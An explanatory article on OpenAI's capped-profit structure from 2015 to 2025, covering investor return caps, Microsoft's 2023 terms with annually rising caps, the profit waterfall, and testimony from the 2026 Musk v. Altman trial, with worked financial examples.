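# Investor objections to OpenAI's capped-profit terms and nonprofit control

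## OpenAI's nonprofit, its company and its investors, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a charity, which set up a subsidiary company in 2019 to raise money from investors. Until October 2025, the subsidiary's contracts limited how much each investor could ever earn and ranked the charity's mission above profit. As the investments grew from millions of dollars to tens of billions, investors objected to these terms, or OpenAI said that they did. Nearly all the objections concerned who owned what, and in what legal form.

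### Why a charity needed a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several others founded the OpenAI nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The founders registered the nonprofit as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025.

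A charity of this kind has no owners, so it cannot sell shares to investors. A share entitles its holder to part of a company's profits and to part of the proceeds if the company is sold or closed. The tax code forbids a charity from passing its earnings to private shareholders or individuals, and its assets must stay in charitable use even if it shuts. It can still accept gifts, borrow, charge for services and own businesses.

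OpenAI relied on donations in its first years. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of that from Musk, plus at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Its research then became too expensive for donations to cover. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, states that the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI. It also wanted to offer engineers something like the stock they could get at other technology firms.

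Whether donations could have covered this is disputed. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out to Altman that Stanford University had raised over $3 billion in a single year. Altman answered that nothing he could have done would have brought much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said the charity's assets were by then worth close to that amount. Stanford is a poor comparison, since it has more than a century of graduates to ask for donations. But the claim that gifts could never have been enough is OpenAI's own estimate, and nobody tested it.

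On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership, or LP, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners contribute money or work and have little say. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. Most of the staff, around 100 people, moved to the new company. The nonprofit also transferred assets to the company in return for a capped stake. OpenAI says an independent appraisal set the value of that stake, which came on top of the nonprofit's right to any profits left after everyone else had reached their cap.

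Charities commonly own businesses. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University who testified at the trial, said this was "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, and gave Mozilla and the Newman's Own pasta sauces as examples. The terms OpenAI offered to outside investors, however, were new.

### The companies by 2023

Four years later OpenAI consisted of a stack of limited liability companies. A limited liability company (LLC) is a private business whose owners, called members, risk only what they put in. The members set most of the rules in a contract called the operating agreement, including who manages the company, who gets paid and in what order, and who may sell their stake. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's companies, even lets the agreement reduce the duties that managers would otherwise owe to members. Working out what an OpenAI investor could demand therefore starts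 with the operating agreement, which overrides much of ordinary company law.

The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP, LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. Financial interests were held separately. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) uses OpenAI's own chart to describe a holding company that combined the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors. The holding company owned the majority of OpenAI Global, LLC, whose future profits they all hoped to share, and Microsoft held a minority interest. An investor could therefore own a good part of the economic value without having any control over the business.

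*OpenAI corporate structure*, a Wikimedia chart by Domdomegg that draws on court filings, shows that OpenAI LP became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023. It was an operating company beneath OpenAI Global and did not become OpenAI Global itself. The holding company, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, dates from March 2023. "Capped-profit company" refers to OpenAI LP in the early years and OpenAI Global afterwards, since each was the business in which returns were capped at the time.

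Employees held their stakes through two further companies. Current and former staff owned units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which owned Aestas, LLC, one of the members of OpenAI Holdings. Outsiders could also acquire stakes through Aestas. Under Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), employees normally earned their units over four years and could sell them in tender offers, which are organized sales at a set price. OpenAI GP, as manager, set the price, the number of units on sale and the permitted buyers. Buyers received units in Aestas Management Company, several companies removed from the business itself, and nobody could transfer an interest without consent.

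### What an investor owned

An ordinary share is a fraction of a company, so its value rises with the company's. One percent of a company is worth $10 million if the company is worth $1 billion, and $10 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. OpenAI's investors instead held a claim on its profits up to an agreed maximum, which for the first round was 100 times the money they put in. The company would pay them only if it made profits and chose to distribute them. The nonprofit owned the residual, meaning whatever profit remained after every capped claim.

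Investors also lacked a protection that shareholders usually expect. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue over a breach. OpenAI said in 2019 that OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that OpenAI created the corresponding duty in its LLC through a contract, the operating agreement. That made the duty strict but also easier to remove than a statutory one, because the parties to a contract can amend it, and an investor offering enough money can ask them to do so.

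In October 2025 a public benefit corporation (PBC) replaced this arrangement. A PBC is a for-profit corporation with a stated public purpose. It issues ordinary shares and sets no limit on returns. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. Under the LLC contract the mission outranked profit, so the move to balancing improved the shareholders' position, apart from any financial gain.

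### Who invested, and when

The main investments, in order:

- In 2019 the first round brought in over $100 million. Khosla Ventures, the firm of the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, supplied $50 million of it at a valuation of $1 billion, which Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, equates to about 5 percent of the company. The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who then sat on the nonprofit's board, also took part.
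- In July 2019 Microsoft committed $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that this was separate from the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.
- Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz, for a total of about $13 billion.
- In April 2023 a group of venture funds put in roughly $300 million at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. Verdict, relaying a report by TechCrunch, named Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive, K2 Global and Founders Fund.
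- In October 2024 Thrive Capital led a round of $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, by the figures in Notice's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) Report* (2024), from a vendor of private-company data. The Japanese group SoftBank first invested around this time; its Vision Fund 2 put in $2.2 billion during the fiscal year, as SoftBank Group recorded in its annual report.
- On March 31, 2025, SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. It brought in co-investors for part of the sum. Its own fund paid $7.5 billion in the first stage, in April, and the last $22.5 billion on December 26, after the restructuring. That left SoftBank with about 11 percent of the company, as it reported in SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.
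- By August 2025 the investment firm Dragoneer had put in $2.8 billion, about a tenth of its funds, Fortune (2025) reported. T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and TPG joined the same round as new investors, alongside Fidelity and several of the venture funds from 2023.

The first backers and the later ones were buying different things. Khosla said in 2023 that OpenAI had been "almost impossible to diligence" (Fortune, 2023), meaning that he could hardly check the business before investing. He recalled sending his firm's investors an apology that admitted how foolhardy the deal looked (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'He wanted to be CEO'*). He also said he wanted the West to have a second serious AI effort besides Google's, because the Chinese company Baidu was hiring engineers nearby. Khosla told these stories after the investment had paid off enormously, and they flatter him. Their outline is still believable,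 because in 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product and said publicly that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only once it had created safe AGI.

An investor in that position expects to lose everything and hopes for a huge multiple. Leaving aside dilution (a stake shrinks as the company issues new shares), a company valued at $1 billion must reach $100 billion to return a hundredfold gain. At the $260 billion valuation SoftBank invested at, OpenAI would have to reach $26 trillion, more than any company has ever been worth. Late-stage investors, who buy into a private company when it is already large and highly valued, do not plan for that. They are paying for an existing business, and by August 2025 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $13 billion a year. An investor at that stage would be pleased to see the money double or triple.

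The terms of an investment matter more when the expected gain is smaller. A fund manager who invests other people's savings has to value each holding regularly and will at some point want to sell it, usually after a stock market listing. Both tasks are fairly simple with ordinary shares but hard with a capped claim in a company that owes its first duty to a charity, and the difficulty matters more when the holding is a tenth of the fund. SoftBank said in its annual report that it shared OpenAI's mission, and in the same passage described the investment as a pillar of its plan to increase its own net asset value.

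Microsoft fits neither group. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that its funding of OpenAI had been commercial from the start, while its technology chief, Kevin Scott, testified that it had invested without expecting profits. Both statements can be true if Microsoft mainly wanted technology and a large customer for its cloud, and saw its share of OpenAI's profits as a bonus. Another Microsoft witness, Michael Wetter, put the revenue it had collected through the relationship at about $9.5 billion. A partner that earns money this way has less reason than a pure investor to worry about a cap, at least in the early years.

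### The kinds of evidence

OpenAI's own pages are good evidence of the terms it offered on a given date, but weaker evidence of what investors wanted. When OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity", it was arguing for a restructuring it wished to carry out, and it named no investor. Contracts such as the Aestas agreement show what people signed, whatever they later said about it, but not whether they minded the terms. Press reports often include complaints, mostly from people who would not give their names, so readers cannot tell how much these people had invested or what they stood to gain by talking.

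The fourth kind is the exhibits and testimony from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Witnesses spoke under oath and faced cross-examination, but most had an interest in the result. Microsoft was a defendant, and Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified, held a stake worth more than $50 million.

Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the charity he had funded into a profit-making business, and that Microsoft had helped them. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued after the statute of limitations had expired. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The jury therefore never ruled on the merits, as Fortune (2026) noted, and there is no finding on which witnesses were right about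 OpenAI's capped terms.

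## The cap on what an investor could earn

OpenAI announced the return cap in March 2019, together with the capped-profit company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, a multiple OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Each later investor would negotiate a cap in advance, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall as its research progressed. Employees' stakes were also capped, and all returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

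The cap started at 100x but had fallen to "single digits" by 2021, Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that year, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. He said "it's come down every time we've raised more money", correcting the common assumption, which Klein had repeated, that every investor had a 100x cap.

Altman presumably meant the cap on new investments, since the first investors already had signed contracts. An exhibit from the Musk trial supports that reading. It lists a $20 million investment by the University of Michigan with a target redemption amount of $2 billion, exactly 100 times as much. The target redemption amount is the return cap in dollars, and once the holder has received that much, its claim counts as paid in full. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* mistook the $2 billion for the stake's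 current value. Michigan would have received that much only if OpenAI had paid out enough profit.

Besides Khosla Ventures' $50 million, The Next Web lists $50 million from Reid Hoffman's foundation, $10 million from a Y Combinator fund, and $3 million from the trust of Paul Buchheit, a former Google engineer. Michigan's money brings the sum to $133 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion separately, under an undisclosed cap. GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from the case, reports that this was 85 percent of everything the limited partners had contributed. The money known to carry a 100x cap was therefore a small part of the total investment even in 2019, and a tiny part by 2025. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) notes that different investors were entitled to different cash flows from the company's future profits.

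### How the cap worked

Suppose an investor puts in an amount I when the company is worth V0, under a cap of k times. If the company is later worth V, an ordinary share bought with the same money is worth I × V/V0. The capped investor receives that sum or k × I, whichever is smaller:

payout = min(I × V/V0, k × I)

The two amounts are equal when V = k × V0. If the company's value rises above that, the cap prevents the investor from earning any more.

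The formula leaves out dilution. If new share issues cut the investor's stake in half, the company has to be worth twice as much before the investor reaches the cap. The formula also assumes that the owners will eventually receive V as money, which was never certain.

The table applies the formula to two investors who each put in $50 million. The first bought in 2019 at a valuation of $1 billion with a 100x cap, as Khosla Ventures did. The second bought at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion with a hypothetical 10x cap.

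| Company value | 2019 investor, no cap | 2019 investor, 100x cap | 2024 investor, no cap | 2024 investor, 10x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $16 million | $16 million |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $32 million | $32 million |
| $157 billion | $7.9 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $5 billion | $271 million | $271 million |
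| $1.57 trillion | $78.5 billion | $5 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $3 trillion | $150 billion | $5 billion | $955 million | $500 million |

The cap limits the 2019 investor's return once OpenAI's valuation exceeds $100 billion. OpenAI had passed that valuation by October 2024, though dilution put the real threshold somewhat higher. For the 2024 investor, the cap applies above $1.57 trillion. The Next Web put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March 2026, which would have given this investor a return of 5.4 times the investment, well below the cap.

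### Why a distant cap still costs money

It may seem odd that anyone would object to a limit that takes effect only after a tenfold gain. The reason is that investments in young companies usually earn their return from a few very large successes. Here is an example with invented odds. An investor thinks there is an 80 percent chance of losing everything, a 15 percent chance of getting back 4 times the money, and a 5 percent chance of getting back 40 times. The expected return is

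0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.6 times the money.

A 10x cap changes only the last outcome, from 40 to 10:

0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1 times the money.

The cap applies in only one case out of 20, but it removes more than half of the expected return. That leaves a 10 percent expected gain on a bet that fails four times out of five, which few professional investors would accept.

The size of the loss depends on the odds. If the investor expected an even chance of losing everything or getting back 5.2 times the money, the expected return would still be 2.6 times the money, and a 10x cap would not reduce it. An investor who objects strongly to a 10x cap at a $157 billion valuation therefore probably believes that OpenAI has a real chance of passing $1.57 trillion, or expects to sell to someone who does.

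A lower price does not fully make up for a cap of this kind. If OpenAI halved the valuation at which it sold the stake, the 4x outcome would become 8x, but the 40x outcome would become 80x and still be capped at 10x. The expected return would rise from 1.1 to 1.7 times the investment. At any price, it could not exceed 2, because the investor has a one-in-five chance of receiving anything and can receive at most 10 times the money. In general, the expected return cannot exceed the chance of success multiplied by the cap, so an investor who wants more than that needs a higher cap or none.

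In September 2024 the cap became part of a negotiation over price. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the valuation in OpenAI's new round depended on whether the company could change its structure and remove the cap. The sources were unnamed, but they had direct knowledge of the deal and were describing one of its conditions, which is better evidence than a complaint. Because the condition covered both the corporate structure and the cap, we can't tell from the report how much the cap alone would have reduced the valuation.

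### The investors' complaint

The clearest complaint about the cap in an investor's own words comes from a Financial Times report of August 30, 2024, which Zafar quotes in *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors*. An unnamed OpenAI investor said that all preferred investors had a profit cap, and that there was a lot of talk of a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside". Preferred investors are normally paid before the holders of ordinary stakes.

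The remark confirms that caps still generally applied to these investors in 2024 and that at least one of them wanted theirs removed. It does not establish that investors had demanded the change, because OpenAI was raising billions of dollars and had its own reasons to offer better terms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly change its corporate structure* (2024) reports that removing the caps was one possibility under discussion, and that the newspaper's sources thought OpenAI might change nothing.

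A cap also makes a stake harder to sell, even before it reduces any payout. Suppose a first-round investor holds 5 percent of OpenAI with a $5 billion cap, when the company is worth $100 billion and is equally likely to double in value or fail. An ordinary 5 percent share would end up worth either $10 billion or nothing, an average of $5 billion. The capped stake would pay either $5 billion or nothing, an average of $2.5 billion. A sensible buyer would therefore offer half as much for the capped stake, although both appear to be worth $5 billion at the current valuation.

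This assumes that the buyer takes over the seller's cap. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, the company that held employees' stakes, a buyer acquired the seller's economic position as it stood unless OpenAI consented to something else. Applied to a cap, that rule would let the buyer earn only what remained under it, not a new multiple of the price paid. This limit also makes capped stakes hard to value in a fund's accounts, because multiplying the fund's percentage by OpenAI's latest valuation can give too high a figure.

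Stakes were hard to sell partly for reasons unrelated to the cap. The Aestas agreement prohibited any sale on an established securities market, and any sale that would take the number of registered holders above 2,000. A buyer whom the company had not admitted as a member could not see its books, and could only pay an accounting firm to check once a year that the right distributions had arrived. The company could also buy out that buyer's stake at fair market value whenever it chose. These rules would have lowered the price of an uncapped stake too. Venture funds may have negotiated less restrictive terms, since this contract was written mainly for employees.

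The cap also mattered when investors compared OpenAI with competitors such as Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with uncapped shares. With the invented odds above, a fund that made 20 equal investments without caps would lose everything on 16, make 4 times its money on three and 40 times on one. It would get back $52 for every $20 invested, compared with $22 if each investment had a 10x cap. A fund manager who saw the two companies as equally promising would have no financial reason to choose OpenAI unless it offered something else, such as a much lower price or, in Microsoft's case, technology and cloud revenue. Engineers comparing job offers faced a similar choice, because OpenAI paid them partly in capped stakes.

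### The case for the cap

OpenAI's founders defended the cap mainly as a way to share wealth. They thought the company that built AGI might earn more than any company in history, and that such a sum should not belong to whoever happened to invest early. Altman said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The blogger TheZvi collected these statements in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a long attack on the later removal of the caps.

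The share of OpenAI's payouts left after all capped claims were paid would depend on how much OpenAI earned. TheZvi cites an estimate by Levine that those claims totaled about $272 billion. If OpenAI's owners eventually received $300 billion, $28 billion, or 9 percent, would be left. If they received $1 trillion, 73 percent would be left. The journalist Garrison Lovely used figures from the economist Anton Korinek that imply OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI, which would leave 99 percent. TheZvi calls that calculation "deeply silly" but accepts its underlying point that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

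Levine's figure was bound to rise, because each new investment under a cap added to the claims that OpenAI had to pay before the nonprofit received its residual. TheZvi thought the estimate was too low even when Levine made it. The lower multiples in later rounds look generous to the public, but the sums invested grew much faster than the multiples fell. The early investors put in $133 million and could receive at most $13.3 billion at 100x. An investment of $40 billion, the size of SoftBank's commitment in 2025, would have a cap of $400 billion at only 10x.

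Altman's second argument was about behavior. In the 2021 interview, he told Klein that OpenAI had been "very nervous" about the incentive for unlimited profit. He said that well-meaning people who try to keep increasing one number can end up doing strange things, and that nobody should have a reason to maximize profit indefinitely with very powerful AI. He argued that a voluntary cap would avoid the worst of this.

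In the resale example, at a valuation of $100 billion, an ordinary shareholder has no reason to oppose a gamble that will either double the company's value or destroy it, since the average result is the same. A first-round investor who has already reached the cap would oppose it, because they could lose $5 billion and gain nothing. But the cap only restrains investors who are close to it. Those far below it want growth as much as any shareholder does, and by 2024 that included the investors who had put in most of the money. The cap also didn't prevent OpenAI from pursuing profit on an investor's behalf. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's second investment, Altman wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", as GeekWire found in the court filings.

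Altman also conceded that the cap could not stop AI companies from racing one another. He told Klein this was the incentive that still worried him most.

### Too high or too low

Some people thought the first cap was too generous to count as a limit. The economist Luigi Zingales, on the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose*, called 100x an "almost infinite return". In July 2019, days before Microsoft announced its investment, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed out in an email to Nadella and other executives that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", she wrote. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return.

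Hood's email shows that in 2019 the investor with the most money at stake had no objection to the cap. The email deserves more weight than most of the evidence on what investors thought, because she wrote it privately, before the deal, with no reason to flatter OpenAI or to complain about it for effect. It became public because Musk's lawyers, who had an interest in showing that the cap was a sham, chose it as an exhibit, but that does not change what she wrote.

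Altman, however, told Klein that the cap would be "somewhat trivial to hit" for a company with a powerful AI. He and Hood were thinking of different futures. In most futures, OpenAI would fail or become an ordinary successful company, and an early investor would never reach the cap. If it built AGI, investors would reach the cap quickly, and nearly all the money would be above it. The founders designed the cap for that case, and whether a particular multiple seems high depends largely on how likely one thinks OpenAI is to build AGI.

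Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because the returns were capped. According to Piedmont Exedra, he considered capped investments in a charity's subsidiary compatible with the charity's mission unless the caps were so high that they allowed unlimited profits. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, suggested that this condition was new and that Musk had earlier testified that a cap was enough. "It depends on how high the cap is", Musk answered, according to *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026). He added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

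This is correct in general, since a cap that no company could ever reach has no effect. But it fits OpenAI's history awkwardly, because the 2019 round that Musk found acceptable had the highest multiple on record, and the later caps he was suing over were lower multiples. He could reply that the total in dollars matters more, and that it had grown enormously. He also had a legal reason to say the wrong happened later. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, and its argument would have been stronger if he had considered the company a betrayal from the day it opened.

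The opposite criticism is that 100x was too low for such a risky investment. Whether it was depends on the chance of success. With a 100x cap, an investor in 2019 who thought OpenAI had one chance in 100 of paying out in full, and would otherwise pay nothing, would only break even on average. At one chance in 10, the expected return was an excellent 10 times the money. Khosla has said that his $50 million was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, according to Fortune (2026), so he evidently thought the odds were good enough. But many others could have invested on similar terms and did not, and some of them may have put the chance nearer to one in 100. Nadella said at the trial that the return on Microsoft's much larger investment could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

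The longer investors waited to be paid, the lower the annual return the cap allowed. A hundredfold return is worth about 26 percent a year if it takes 20 years to arrive, and about 12 percent if it takes 40. A tenfold return over 20 years is also worth about 12 percent a year, which is modest for an investment that will probably fail. In 2019 OpenAI gave no date for paying investors, and a fixed multiple did not compensate them for waiting. OpenAI later addressed this by adding a 20 percent annual increase to the cap.

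## Microsoft's 2023 terms and the 20 percent annual rise in the caps

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo about investing another $10 billion in OpenAI. This would bring Microsoft's total investment to $13 billion, for which the memo gave a target redemption amount of $92 billion. Musk's lawyers brought up the memo at the trial in May 2026. According to GeekWire, a footnote said the $92 billion would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) adds that it would also rise with inflation, and keep rising until Microsoft had received the full amount.

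Nadella confirmed the figures on the witness stand. The memo is good evidence of the terms because Smith wrote it to inform Microsoft's directors, three years before the trial. The Information and The Economist had already reported the annual increase in 2023, though OpenAI had not announced it. The Economist described the increase as a change to the rule that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

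### What the $92 billion was

The $92 billion is about 7.1 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment, which fits Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple. It was a contractual ceiling, and Microsoft might receive far less, but press accounts of the trial tended to present it as a forecast, as in Bloomberg Law's headline *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

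Nadella made the same point in court. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said "Not bad" of the $92 billion, Nadella replied, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" That range was reasonable in January 2023. Deal documents that Fortune had seen put OpenAI's expected costs for 2022 at $544.5 million and its revenue at just under $30 million, and did not project when it would make a profit.

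The multiple of 7.1 is inexact because nobody outside the two companies knows what the investment cost Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft had spent significant capital beyond the $13 billion. But in *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up with ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) thought that much of the $10 billion might be computing on Microsoft's own cloud, which costs Microsoft less to supply than a customer would pay.

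Kahn also read the $92 billion as profit on top of the $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion. The total is probably $92 billion, because accounts of the memo treat that figure as the whole return and a target redemption amount is by definition a total.

### The order of payment

The 2023 terms set out who would receive OpenAI's profits and in what order. Investors call this kind of arrangement a waterfall, because each level is paid only after the level above has received its full share. The steps below combine trial testimony with the deal documents described by Fortune (2023) and by Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT*.

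1. The "first close partners" recovered the money they had put in. Fortune could not establish who they were, but they were probably the investors of 2019, such as Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. The first-round investments known from the trial came to only $133 million, so this step would have been over quickly.
2. Microsoft took 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
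3. Microsoft's share then fell to 49 percent, which it kept until it reached its cap of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees together took another 49 percent, until they had received about $150 billion.
4. Each claim ended when its holder had received the target redemption amount.
5. The nonprofit took the residual.

Kahn's later version, in which the venture funds then buying employees' shares split the $150 billion with other holders, makes more sense than Fortune's first report, which assigned the sum to those funds alone. The first report can't be right, because the funds put in only about $300 million, and $150 billion would have been 500 times that.

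If OpenAI had distributed $100 billion of profits under these terms, before any annual increase in the caps, Microsoft would have received about $53 billion. Its claim would have ended after OpenAI had distributed roughly $179 billion. The two 49 percent shares leave 2 percent, which presumably went to the nonprofit, since it held a small capped claim as well as the residual.

The accounts differ on what would have happened next. Kahn wrote that Microsoft's stake would pass to the nonprofit once Microsoft reached its cap, so that OpenAI was in effect "lending the company to Microsoft". On that reading, the nonprofit's share of profits would have jumped to 51 percent after $179 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said that the residual began only after every holder had received its full amount, which required $275 billion. The calculations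 below use Schizer's figure because he was describing the 2023 agreement under oath, whereas Kahn was summarizing documents from a deal still in progress.

None of this seems to have deterred investors at the time. Kahn's sources said the sale of employees' shares in January 2023 was heavily oversubscribed, although its buyers would have had to wait while Microsoft took three-quarters of the profits. Many of them may not have planned to wait for profits because, as Fortune pointed out, an active market in OpenAI stakes could give venture investors their return sooner.

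### What 20 percent a year adds up to

The table shows Microsoft's target redemption amount after each increase, leaving out inflation. The last column assumes that all the claims in Schizer's total rose at the same rate. Schizer spoke of increases for investors generally, and The Economist's report also suggests that the rule applied beyond Microsoft, but it may not have covered the nonprofit's own small claim.

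| Number of increases | Microsoft's target | Multiple of $13 billion | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $92.0 billion | 7.1 | $275 billion |
| 1 | $110.4 billion | 8.5 | $330 billion |
| 2 | $132.5 billion | 10.2 | $396 billion |
| 3 | $159.0 billion | 12.2 | $475 billion |
| 4 | $190.8 billion | 14.7 | $570 billion |

Molo told the court that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. This is correct, since a sum growing 20 percent a year doubles in 3.8 years. If 2.5 percent annual inflation were added, Microsoft's target after four increases would be about $210 billion. After 15 increases, even without inflation, its cap would exceed the 100x cap that OpenAI gave its first investors.

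The increase answered the objection that a fixed multiple pays nothing for waiting. An investor who requires a return of 20 percent a year regards $120 next year as equal to $100 today. To such an investor, $92 billion paid ten years from now is worth

92 / 1.2^10 = $14.9 billion today,

which is barely more than the $13 billion Microsoft put in. With a fixed cap, then, Microsoft could have waited ten years, received the maximum and hardly gained anything by this standard. If the cap rises by 20 percent a year, the two rates cancel out:

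92 × 1.2^t / 1.2^t = $92 billion, whatever the number of years t.

From 2025 on, the cap would have risen 20 percent a year, so late payment would not have reduced its present value for an investor who required a 20 percent return, and would have increased it for one who required less. At a required return of 10 percent, a cap that grows for ten years before payment is worth about $220 billion today. A large, patient company such as Microsoft could therefore have gained from being paid late, as long as OpenAI eventually earned enough to pay.

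Kahn assumed that OpenAI's profit would be $350 million in 2024 and double every year, which he called hugely optimistic. Even then, he estimated, Microsoft would need about a decade to collect everything. He did not mention the annual increase in the cap. On his profit figures, Microsoft would reach a fixed cap of $92 billion at the end of 2032. With the increase, it would reach its cap in 2035, after collecting about $500 billion if the 20 percent applied only to the unpaid balance, or about $680 billion if it applied to the whole target. It is unclear from the published accounts which method the contract used.

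The annual increase in the caps mattered only if OpenAI made enough profit to pay investors more than the original caps allowed. If OpenAI had distributed $100 billion in total and then failed, Microsoft would have received $53 billion with or without the increase.

### The cost to the nonprofit

Schizer's main complaint was that the 2023 agreement gave the nonprofit too little. The nonprofit's claim was $6.08 billion of the $275 billion, or 2.2 percent, and Microsoft's was 15 times as large. OpenAI had calculated the nonprofit's claim from the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed, which the agreement valued at $60.8 million. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's, and said that if it was, "maybe they should have just done this without the nonprofit".

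The comparison makes the nonprofit's terms look worse than they were. The nonprofit's $6.08 billion cap was 100 times its $60.8 million contribution, the same multiple the first investors had and a far higher one than Microsoft's. By the values in the agreement, Microsoft had put in 214 times as much as the nonprofit for a claim 15 times as large. The 2.2 percent figure also leaves out the nonprofit's control of the company and the residual, which was supposed to be its main reward.

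Whether $60.8 million was a reasonable price for the technology matters more. At the same multiple, a valuation ten times as high would have given the nonprofit a claim of $60.8 billion. OpenAI says an independent appraiser valued the nonprofit's stake, and research without a product is hard to price. But everyone buying in benefited from a low figure, and the nonprofit could not renegotiate after ChatGPT made the value of the research clear.

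Schizer's other criticism, that the annual increases for investors would come out of the residual, is harder to answer. The nonprofit had accepted a small claim at the start in return for everything above the caps, and the increase raised those caps every year.

If OpenAI is worth V0 today and grows at a rate g, the residual after t years is

V0 × (1 + g)^t − 275 × 1.2^t (in billions of dollars),

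or nothing if the result is negative. When g is below 20 percent, the second term eventually overtakes the first, however large the company was to begin with. The next table starts from a value of $500 billion, OpenAI's implied valuation in October 2025. It treats that value as money the owners could actually receive, and ignores inflation and any claims OpenAI sold after the 2023 agreement.

| Company's annual growth | Residual at the start | After 4 years | After 8 years |
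|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $225 billion | $162 billion | nothing |
| 20 percent | $225 billion | $467 billion | $967 billion |
| 30 percent | $225 billion | $858 billion | $2,896 billion |

If the company grows 10 percent a year, a respectable rate for most large companies, the residual disappears in the seventh year, even though the company has nearly doubled in value. If it grows 20 percent a year, the nonprofit's share stays at 45 percent forever, and the share rises only if growth is faster than that.

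OpenAI's valuation grew faster than the caps, from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, so the residual was getting closer over that period. But a valuation does not pay off any claims, and the first increase alone would have added $55 billion to the total. The Next Web put OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2026 at $25 billion and its losses at $14 billion a year. The claims would have kept growing until OpenAI had very large profits to distribute, or its owners could sell the company or list it on a stock market.

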